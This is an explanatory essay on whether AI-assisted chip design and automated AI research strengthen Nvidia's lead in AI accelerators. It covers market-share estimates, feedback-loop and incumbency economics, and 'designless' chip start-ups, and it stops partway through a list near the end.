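# Whether AI-designed chips and automated AI research entrench the leader in AI hardware

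## How AI chips are designed, made and sold, and who leads

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to run the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. Companies use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run the trained model for users, which is called inference. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, a Californian company that started with chips for video games. Google's accelerators are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's are called Trainium.

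Nvidia leads this market by a wide margin. Its lead is now debated in AI policy because AI systems help engineers design chips and do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. That suggests a loop in which better chips train better AI, which then designs better chips. Whether the loop favours the leader depends on which steps of chip-making AI can speed up, who owns the AI, and what else holds newcomers back.

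### From architecture to data centre

Nvidia's B200, a GPU first shipped in late 2024, went through the same stages as any other accelerator. Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats it will handle, how much memory it needs and how fast it must exchange data with neighbouring chips. They test these choices by simulating how the chip would run the AI models they expect customers to be using when it ships.

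Logic designers then turn the plan into code in a hardware description language, which specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check the code against the specification, mostly by simulating huge numbers of cases and, for some parts, by mathematical proof. Verification takes up a large part of a project's labour because a fault in a manufactured chip can mean months of waiting for a corrected one, whereas a software fault can be patched overnight.

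Physical design, or layout, comes next. Programs translate the code into logic gates, give each gate a position on the silicon and route the wires between them. Engineers adjust the result and rerun the programs until every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its limits for power and heat. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of these programs, known as electronic design automation (EDA) software. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS, says that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer and that design companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees.

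Tape-out is the moment when the finished design files go to the manufacturer. Nvidia is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the world's supply of advanced AI chips as coming almost entirely from one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, and much of the data below is its work.) TSMC makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and uses them to print the circuits onto silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. It then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the fraction that work, called the yield, strongly affects the cost of a chip.

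A B200 contains two large dies and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply HBM. Joining the processor and memory into one unit is called advanced packaging, a separate manufacturing step with its own factories. Technicians test the dies on the wafer and the whole unit after packaging. Epoch AI estimates that all this costs about $6,400 per B200, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, gave the price as $30,000 to $40,000.

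Nvidia assembles some of the servers that hold its chips, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble others. Nvidia sells most chips of the B200's generation, called Blackwell, in racks of 72 GPUs. Estimates collected by Epoch AI range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million a rack. The data centre's owner also needs networking, storage, cooling and a power supply. A working AI data centre draws roughly twice the total rated power of its accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database. The owner is usually a cloud company, which uses the machines for its own products or rents them out.

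Google, by contrast, sets the high-level architecture of the TPU and leaves the physical design to Broadcom, a chip company that also orders the manufacturing from TSMC and sells Google the finished chips. A newcomer can likewise outsource most of the stages after architecture if it gives a partner part of the savings. It would still need a foundry, and Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC, whose capacity is scarce.

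### Kernels, CUDA and two ways of selling

An accelerator needs software written for it. The lowest level of that software consists of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Programmers tune each kernel to the memory sizes and arithmetic units of a particular chip, so a kernel tuned for one company's accelerator usually runs badly on another's, or not at all.

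Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, its programming platform, which comes with large libraries of ready-made kernels. In *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, Koh (2026) cites Omdia analyst Su Lian Jye, who says CUDA appeals to programmers because it spares them from coding complex functions from scratch. But a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia, which makes switching a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. This is why many accounts of Nvidia's position treat CUDA as a barrier to entry.

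Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer can order. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium began as custom chips, which a company commissions mainly for its own data centres. OpenAI also has a custom chip, Jalapeño. A custom chip only has to run its owner's software well, so its designers can leave out features that other customers would want, and its owner doesn't need CUDA. The owner also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin.

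The line between the two kinds has blurred in 2026, because Google's TPU now has enough outside customers to be effectively a merchant chip. Within two days in October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In a securities filing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs.

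### Why the market-share figures differ

Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to about 80%. Most of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

Revenue is the most familiar measure, but it overstates the share of a company that charges high prices. Suppose a merchant chip and a custom chip provide the same computing power and cost $6,400 each to make. The merchant seller keeps a 75% margin and charges $25,600, while the custom chip's manufacturing partner keeps 50% and charges $12,800. If the two sell in equal numbers, each accounts for half of the computing power, but the merchant chip takes two-thirds of the revenue. The gap widens further if the count leaves out chips that companies order for themselves. Koh cites industry estimates of around 80% for Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data-centre chips. She doesn't give the basis of these estimates,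 but one would expect a figure of that size from counting sales in dollars.

Epoch AI measures computing power instead. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. On this measure, Nvidia's share of all the computing power sold since the series began fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025, when Google had 18%.

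Nvidia's 100% share in early 2022 deserves little weight because Epoch AI's counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. Google was already using TPUs in early 2022, but the data didn't include them. Some of the later fall in Nvidia's share is real and some comes from adding rivals to the data, but the series doesn't show how much is due to each before 2024.

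Sales in a single quarter reflect the current market better than the cumulative total does. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025. It includes Nvidia's percentage, and the other percentages were calculated by division.

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
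| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

A cumulative share falls only while the current quarter's share is below it. Nvidia's quarterly and cumulative shares were about equal at the end of 2025, so its cumulative share had roughly stopped falling. Google's quarterly share was above its cumulative 18%, so Google was still gaining share, apparently more from smaller designers than from Nvidia. These inferences are uncertain because most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

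The evidence for 2026 is patchier. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. That was 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, because the mix had shifted to more powerful TPUs. The whole market is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, the 4.5 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would have become about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's 2 million would be some 22% of the total, a share almost unchanged. Nvidia's share of the same quarter is less certain. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026), published in November, puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths, which could be a small decline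 from 65% or just rounding.

If annual sales grow 2.5-fold each year, chips sold in the past year make up 60% of all those ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and chips sold in the past two years make up 84%. Nvidia's stock of older machines therefore protects it less than it would in a mature industry. A rival that won most of the new orders would overtake Nvidia's installed total within a couple of years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The companies that own this capacity are mostly not the ones that designed the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most of any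 company because of its TPUs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Who leads in AI hardware therefore depends on whether leadership means designing the chips that fill the data centres or controlling the machines.

Peak arithmetic is a suitable measure for training models, where arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck, but running AI agents depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares an index that takes these into account with the plain count of 8-bit operations, which grew only 2.6 times over the same year. Ranking designers by that index might give a rather different order from the table above.

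### Nvidia and AMD in late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion, and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, was 74.8%. The data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, up 110%. That business had brought in $15 billion in all of Nvidia's 2023 fiscal year, which ended just after the launch of ChatGPT.

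According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing, the company expects its gross margin to slip to 71 to 72% the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. The forecast assumes no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres, because the United States bans the export of Nvidia's best chips to China. Two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon, supply much of that market instead. Nvidia also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, a sum few competitors could match.

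Nvidia's margin of about 75% is evidence of market power, and it is also the best reason for its customers to look for alternatives. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024. Several of the largest cloud companies, which buy the most, have their own accelerators and are trying to depend less on Nvidia.

AMD is Nvidia's nearest rival among sellers of merchant chips. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% in the third quarter of 2026 to a record $8.5 billion (Kovar 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That is less than the $9.2 billion Nvidia spent on operating expenses, including research, in its own quarter. AMD's data-centre segment also combines its Instinct AI accelerators with its EPYC server processors. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that server sales to both cloud companies and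 other businesses had more than doubled. If server processors grew by over 100% and the segment by 97%, the accelerators must have grown by less than 97%, and so more slowly than Nvidia's data-centre business. New AMD models were only starting to reach customers, so the next few quarters will be a better test.

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive and left the board with immediate effect. Koh attributes the resignation to revelations about his private life, which also intensified scrutiny of whether Nvidia's chips had reached China in breach of US export rules. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a former head of the EDA company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The record quarter closed before these events, so its results don't show how Nvidia will do without Huang. The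 Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had begun to win over customers before he left, and said his departure would probably reinforce the shift.

### Self-reinforcing and persistent leads

None of these figures shows whether Nvidia's lead is self-reinforcing. A lead is persistent if it lasts for any reason, but it is self-reinforcing only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster than its rivals, which widens the gap.

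Suppose a leader releases a chip every year, each twice as good as the last, and a rival matches each one twelve months later. The leader's newest chip is always twice as good as the rival's. This lead could persist for decades without being self-reinforcing. Now suppose the leader uses its better chips to run better AI, and this AI shortens its design cycle to eleven months, then ten, while the rival still takes twelve. The lead is then self-reinforcing, because it causes the rival to fall further behind with every generation.

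Let G be the number of months the rival needs to catch up with the leader's current chip, and suppose this gap changes at a rate of k × G per year. If k is above zero, the gap grows exponentially. If k is zero, the gap stays the same. If k is below zero, the gap closes, though perhaps slowly. At k = −0.1, for example, about half of it remains after seven years. A lead can therefore persist while it shrinks, and a high market share in any one year is compatible with all three cases.

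A widening gap doesn't prove that k is positive either. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew faster than AMD's over the past year, but that may be because Nvidia had ordered more manufacturing capacity in advance, or because its new products arrived at a better moment. Proving that k is positive requires finding the mechanism by which a current lead speeds up the leader's future chips, and showing that it outweighs whatever helps the rivals.

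People who have thought about AI's effect on the chip industry hold four main positions:

- The chip leader pulls further ahead, because it has the most money, engineering data and computing power with which to put AI to work on its next chips.
- Entry becomes easier, because AI design tools let a small team do work that used to take thousands of engineers.
- The lead passes to the companies that own the best AI models, because they can turn those models to designing chips for their own use.
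- Manufacturing capacity decides who leads, because even a much better design is worth little to a company that can't get the wafers, memory and packaging to build it.

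## The case that AI research widens the leader's advantage

The view that Nvidia will pull further ahead rests on a cycle:

1. Nvidia sells the most chips, so it can spend the most on research.
2. It has a long history of designing and testing AI chips, so it has the most records on which to train AI models for chip design.
3. It gets its own new chips before anyone else and can use them to run those models.
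4. Its next chips therefore arrive sooner or perform better, which wins more sales and pays for the next round.

### How the cycle would work

Nvidia's operating expenses in its latest quarter exceeded AMD's data-centre revenue. Until now, a bigger budget could speed up chip design only to a limited extent, because good engineers are scarce and large teams are hard to coordinate. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could loosen that limit, since a company with enough computers can start a thousand more of them.

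Jensen Huang made a version of this argument in April 2026. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Patel asked him whether cheap software would turn Nvidia's designs into a commodity, since Nvidia essentially sends TSMC a file. Huang replied that the number of engineers is the limit today, but agents will support them and let them explore far more designs. He also said that agents weren't yet good enough at using software tools.

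Design records are harder to buy than computers because companies keep them to themselves. A model that learns to design chips needs examples of past designs and their results: which layouts met their timing requirements, which bugs simulation caught, and which faults appeared only in the manufactured chip. Nvidia already trains internal models on its own records, while a start-up has none to train on.

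Nvidia also uses its own hardware to design more hardware. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company runs the design software for its future chips on Vera, its new central processing unit (CPU), and is using Vera to help design its successor, Rosa, due in 2028. In Nvidia's early tests, two programs for checking designs, one from Cadence and one from Synopsys, ran 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on AMD's Epyc server processors. According to *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), CPUs suit this work better than GPUs because simulating a circuit and proving it correct both depend on fast individual processor cores.

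Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, and engineers spend 12 of those months waiting for simulations and proofs. Processors 1.5 times as fast would cut the waiting to 8 months and the project to 20. A second 1.5-fold speed-up would save only 2.7 months, and a third 1.8, because less waiting remains each time. However fast Nvidia's processors become, they can't save more than the original 12 months. To shorten the project further, AI would also have to do the engineering work that fills the other 12.

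Releasing a chip even a few months earlier can be valuable. If the best chip's performance doubles every year, a chip that arrives three months early is about 19% better than what buyers would otherwise have had then (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). If the improvement is in performance per watt, a cloud company with a fixed supply of electricity would pay a lot for it.

### Automated researchers and the dominant chip

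Nvidia could also gain from AI research unrelated to chip design. AI developers increasingly use AI systems to look for better training methods and model designs. These systems test ideas by running experiments on whatever accelerators the developer has.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes an idea as winning the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be better. Suppose methods A and B produce equally good models, and B needs 20% fewer operations. On the dominant chip, A keeps 60% of the arithmetic units busy and B only 40%. B then takes 1.2 times as long as A (0.8 × 60/40), and the researcher drops it. On a chip where both methods kept the same share of units busy, B would have taken 20% less time than A.

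An automated system that made thousands of such comparisons on Nvidia GPUs would accumulate methods that suit those GPUs. Other developers would adopt the methods and buy the chips that run them best, and Nvidia's architects would tune the next chip to the same methods. Hooker wrote about human researchers, so extending her argument to automated research is an inference, but speeding up the search would not remove the bias. She also warned that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to leave "the beaten path of research ideas". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to generative AI. Chip designers have optimised their hardware for transformers, the design behind most language models, and this could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once.

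The lottery is a problem for Nvidia because it favours whichever chip the researchers use. Patel told Huang that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models at the time, were trained on Google's TPUs. Automated researchers at Google would presumably find methods that suit TPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence the hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widespread helps create a market for them.

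Huang's answer was that Nvidia's GPUs can be programmed to run almost anything, so they are the natural place to try a new kind of model. He said that progress in manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year, and that the Blackwell generation was up to 50 times as energy-efficient as the one before because Nvidia had worked on models, kernels, networking and processors together. Nvidia sells these chips, and the gain is unlikely to be that large on every task. But if most progress comes from designing chips and algorithms together, automated research will most help companies that can change both, such as Nvidia and Google.

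### Forethought's three feedback loops

The most detailed account of AI improving its own hardware comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that could produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress that begins once AI systems can build better AI.

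| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor companies | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

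The percentages are rough judgements for the case where AI has fully automated the work in question and neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way. A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then comes faster than the last.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, and finally chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, AI developers can generate the training data themselves, and results come back quickly. Chip technology involves more varied tasks and requires physical experiments, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that aren't AI developers. This last point supports the idea that a chip company's private records are valuable. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots. Within chip technology, Forethought expects design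 work like Nvidia's to produce gains sooner than research on manufacturing equipment, since a factory can often start printing a new design immediately.

Who gains power depends on which feedback loops drive AI progress. If software improvements are enough, power goes to whoever owns the most accelerators and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and could end up with a single company. If progress also requires better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence because they control parts of the supply chain. If it also requires many more factories, Forethought expects power to spread even more widely, with larger roles for countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

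Forethought treats Nvidia, TSMC, the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the rest of the chip industry as one block, so none of this shows that Nvidia will widen its lead over AMD. Forethought's main evidence is also industry-wide, namely that each doubling of all hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Only in the software case does it suggest that a single company might dominate, and that company would own both accelerators and algorithms, whereas Nvidia sells most of its accelerators to other companies.

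Faster progress across the industry could help the leader even if its lead in months stays the same. When performance doubles every year, a rival 12 months behind has a chip with half the performance of the leader's. If AI raises the pace to fourfold a year for everyone, the same rival's chip has only a quarter of the performance, which gives buyers a much stronger reason to choose the leader's.

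### Who makes the claim about Nvidia

The claim that Nvidia benefits from a self-reinforcing loop comes mainly from Nvidia and from people writing for investors. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a promotional document, credits CUDA with a "developer flywheel" and quotes *Forbes* on its 4 million developers and more than 3,000 optimised applications. Huang told Patel that developers want their software to run on as many machines as possible, and that they write for CUDA first because several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use. This loop is in sales and software, and it would exist even without AI-designed chips.

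*Nvidia (NVDA) Uses Own Chips for Design*, an article on the investors' website Insider Monkey, makes the hardware version of this argument. It says Nvidia "just closed a loop that sounds almost recursive" while AMD relies on rivals. This overstates the contrast, because the processors that Vera beat in Nvidia's tests were AMD's own, so AMD has in-house chips that run the same design software, though more slowly. A single 1.5-fold improvement also doesn't establish a trend.

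### Whether a leader wants to widen its lead

A company that could pull further ahead might prefer to spend less and enjoy its profits. Economists have argued about this for decades, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviews the debate. Gilbert had himself published one of its central results in 1982, with David Newbery. In their model, a monopolist and a would-be entrant compete for the patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more on research is certain to get it. The invention is an improvement that leaves the old technology still able to compete. Take these illustrative profits, before research costs:

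| Outcome | Monopolist's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents | $100 million | $0 |
| The monopolist wins the patent | $120 million | $0 |
| The entrant wins the patent | $35 million | $60 million |

The entrant will spend up to $60 million to win. The monopolist will spend up to $85 million, because it earns $120 million if it wins and $35 million if it loses. It can therefore keep the entrant out by spending just over $60 million. Competition lowers prices, so two competing firms earn $95 million between them, whereas a monopolist with the new technology earns $120 million. The monopolist is willing to pay to protect that difference. Economists call this the efficiency effect.

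Without the threat of entry, the same invention is worth only $20 million to the monopolist, because the new profit of $120 million replaces $100 million that it was already earning. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that an inventor in a competitive industry gains more from the same invention than a secure monopolist does, because the inventor has no such profit to lose. This replacement effect makes a leader slow to innovate when it has no fear of entry.

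Which effect is stronger depends partly on how certain research is. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) assumes that spending raises the chance of a patent rather than guaranteeing one, and finds that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. If a new chip would earn $200 million and make an old one that earns $100 million worthless, the entrant would gain the full $200 million. The monopolist would gain only $100 million if it expects the entrant to fail, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert cautions that the result can reverse when the old product is a close substitute for the new one, and in some plausible examples the incumbent then invests more than twice as much as the entrant. Steady improvements therefore tend to favour Nvidia, but a chip that made GPUs obsolete would favour a challenger.

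Arrow's argument concerned cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas accelerators are new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the product is new, because it can sell the old and new products side by side. But Gilbert reviews the evidence and finds little support for the idea that monopoly promotes new products, and some for the opposite.

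The 1982 result also fits the chip industry poorly. It assumes a monopolist with no existing competitors and a single patent that blocks every other way into the market. Nvidia already competes with Google, AMD and Amazon, and no single patent covers the accelerator. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, found another hidden assumption, that nobody can sell the patent. If they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. It might then sell the patent to the incumbent, so the monopoly could survive even though the incumbent was no longer the better inventor.

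### Learning curves and growing leads

Design records resemble a learning curve, in which a company's costs fall as its experience grows. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that sell similar products to a series of buyers and whose costs fall with each sale. The leader has "increasing dominance" if it is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" if its chance of winning also rises with its lead. The second is closer to the claim about Nvidia. Cabral and Riordan proved that both occur if firms care either very little or very much about future profits. They also built examples in which neither occurs, so a learning curve alone doesn't guarantee a growing lead.

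In the stronger case, learning makes the firms worse off, although society gains. A plausible reason is that each firm cuts its prices to win the early sales, from which it learns the most. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% doesn't look like the result of such a price war.

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, looked for general conditions under which a leader invests more than its rivals. In the basic version of their model, there are four:

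- When one firm invests more, its rivals gain less from investing.
- The better a firm's rivals already are, the less it gains from investing.
- The better a firm already is, the more it gains from investing.
- Improvement doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs the others.

The first three often hold because the same improvement is worth more to a firm that sells more chips. An improvement worth $500 a chip brings $1.5 billion to a firm that sells three million chips and $100 million to one that sells 200,000. Each sale the leader wins also makes the improvement less valuable to the rival.

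However, Athey and Schmutzler show that a leader that invests more may not gain market share if the whole market is growing. Suppose the leader sells 70 chips and its rival 30, both improve equally, and demand doubles to 200. In the simplest version of their model, the two firms split the extra 100 sales evenly, so the leader sells 120 of 200 and its share falls from 70% to 60%. It would have to improve considerably faster than its rival to keep its old share. This matters a lot for Nvidia because sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year.

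### What AI-assisted design would have to satisfy

For AI to widen Nvidia's lead in the way these models describe, several assumptions would have to hold. The first looks the weakest.

- Nvidia has to keep the gains to itself. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell AI agents for chip design, largely built on Nvidia's own technology. Nvidia's rivals can buy those agents. Nvidia is also working with Cadence and Synopsys to tune their programs for Vera, and it sells its processors to other companies. What it keeps is a head start on new hardware and its private records.

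- More records have to keep making design models better. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated research. If each addition to that experience helps less than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader, who can afford to coast. If a model trained on the records of twenty chips is barely better than one trained on ten, Nvidia's archive protects it from start-ups but hardly from AMD.

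- Old experience has to apply to new chips. Athey and Schmutzler note that a leader's advantage weakens when firms move to a radically different technology, because earlier expertise is then of little use. AI tools that make it cheap to try unfamiliar architectures could bring that about, although the hardware lottery pushes the other way.

- Rivals have to give ground. In Athey and Schmutzler's model, the leader's tendency to invest more can disappear when there are more than two firms and they are patient enough to plan far ahead. Google and Amazon can fund chip projects for years out of their other businesses, and each dollar of Nvidia's margin that they avoid paying is a reason to continue.

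- A better chip has to bring in more sales. That requires Nvidia to get enough wafers, memory and packaging to meet the extra demand, and its reserved factory capacity would help it do so even if AI had contributed nothing to the design.

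## The case that AI design tools make entry easier

Few engineers know how to take a large accelerator from architecture to tape-out, and most of them work for a handful of companies. If AI systems can do most of that work, a newcomer that would need thousands of engineers today might need only a few dozen people and a software licence. The same tools would cut Nvidia's design costs too, but Nvidia can already afford to design chips and most of its would-be rivals can't.

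Chip design skill seems to be scarce, although many of the figures come from companies that sell tools to relieve the shortage. Synopsys (2023) cited a projected shortfall of 15 to 30% in chip designers by 2030. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese investment analysis, puts the industry's spending on design labour at over $80 billion a year and reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire engineers who know advanced EDA software. The start-up Cognichip refers to a shortage of more than a million designers by 2030. That looks far too high, because Deloitte's widely repeated estimate of about a million extra workers covered all jobs in the chip industry.

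### Companies that own chips without designing them

At Google, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges a chip's components on the silicon. Google used it in four generations of TPU. The two left in 2025 to found Ricursive Intelligence, and they described its aim in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of their investors. People once believed that every serious chip company needed its own factory, until TSMC made it possible to be "fabless". Goldie thinks valuable companies could now be "designless" too. Such a company would provide the AI models it wants to run and receive a chip suited to them, without employing the hundreds or thousands of designers that a custom chip now requires.

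Investors have put a lot of money into this idea. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that by January 2026 Ricursive had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation with fewer than ten employees. Goldie says the company will cut chip design time from two or three years to weeks. Peddie notes that critics say self-improving AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks, and AlphaChip itself handled one part of physical design.

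Architect Labs also uses the word "designless" and has a more definite target. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (2026) reports that the start-up, which has about 18 people, is going after the custom-chip business of Broadcom and Marvell. The target is sensible because Google is already partly designless through its arrangement with Broadcom. The start-ups offer a cheaper and more complete version of a service that only the largest buyers have been able to afford.

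In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator that its AI system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Nobody has manufactured Redwood as its own chip, so the claimed 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia Jetson is a projection. That Jetson is a small module for robots and other devices, and is far less powerful than the B200.

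Cognichip sells its system to companies that already have designers. It says that one engineer at a large fabless company took a 55-page specification through logic design, verification and optimisation in a few days, which would have taken a full team four to five months. That result may not be typical, and it covers only the front end of the process, before layout. Cognichip names two customers, neither of which competes with Nvidia in data centres: Renesas, known for automotive chips, and SiTime, which makes timing chips.

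Ricursive's first customers may be established chip companies. Mirhoseini lists Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as the kind of company it will serve at first, since they already design chips and want to do it faster. Companies without designers come later. The tools would then help established firms first, so the order in which customers get them matters almost as much as how good the tools become.

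Finding training data is a harder problem for the start-ups, since they have no archive like Nvidia's. Huxiu considers data and proven circuit blocks the main barriers in chip design. It expects start-ups that make their own chips to have the most trouble, since chip companies will see them as competitors and refuse to share. It prefers companies that add AI agents to a customer's existing process and learn from the work.

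The start-ups' answer is synthetic data, meaning computer-generated practice designs. Goldie says it can provide orders of magnitude more examples than any customer could share, and that Ricursive doesn't want to train on customers' designs, to keep them private. Cognichip's product chief, Stelios Diamantidis, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the company has more than ten million training samples, some of its own design and some synthetic. If this works, Nvidia's archive becomes a much weaker barrier. But AlphaChip's creators say its advantage over human layouts grew with each TPU generation because it had trained on more real TPU blocks. Training on synthetic designs would have to bring similar gains, and no start-up has yet shown that with a data-centre accelerator.

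### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that is considering its own chip has to weigh a large one-off cost against a saving on every unit. Let F be the fixed cost of designing the chip, P the price of the leader's chip and C the price of a custom chip that does the same work. The custom chip pays once the company has bought enough units:

break-even volume = F ÷ (P − C)

For example, if a custom chip has a fixed design cost of $500 million and a price of $12,800, and the leader's chip is priced at $30,800, the custom chip saves $18,000 per unit and breaks even at about 27,800 units. If AI halves the design cost, the break-even volume also halves, to about 13,900.

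| Chips bought over the design's life | Net saving per chip, design cost $500 million | Net saving per chip, design cost $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −$7,000 | $5,500 |
| 100,000 | $13,000 | $15,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $17,500 | $17,750 |

Cheaper chip design turns a loss into a profit for a company that needs 20,000 chips, but adds about 1.4% to the already worthwhile saving of a company that needs a million.

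Better-sourced inputs give a wide range but support the same conclusion. At Huang's price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, and a custom price still at $12,800 (which assumes a 50% margin for the manufacturing partner), the saving is $17,200 to $27,200 per chip. The Next Web gives the fixed cost only as "hundreds of millions of dollars". If that means $200 million to $900 million, the break-even volume is between about 7,400 and 52,300 chips.

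At Broadcom's recent rate of about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, Google passes the 27,800-chip mark in about three days. Cheaper design won't change whether Google or a buyer of similar size makes its own chips. It could lead such buyers to make more kinds of chip, such as one for training and several for running different models, because each kind would need fewer units to pay for itself.

Halving the design cost would make custom chips worthwhile for some buyers that are smaller than Google but still rich. About 390 of Nvidia's racks, which together hold 27,800 GPUs, cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion. Halving the design cost therefore opens custom chips to buyers that would otherwise spend roughly $500 million to $1 billion on Nvidia's racks. These might include a mid-sized AI developer, a carmaker or a government. A company that rents only a few thousand GPUs would still be too small to justify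 a custom chip.

Start-ups that want to sell chips to others need a higher sales volume, because they have to give buyers a reason to switch. One that passed half of the $18,000 saving on to its customers would need to sell about 55,600 chips, or 27,800 if its design cost halved.

Several things could make the threshold fall by less than half:

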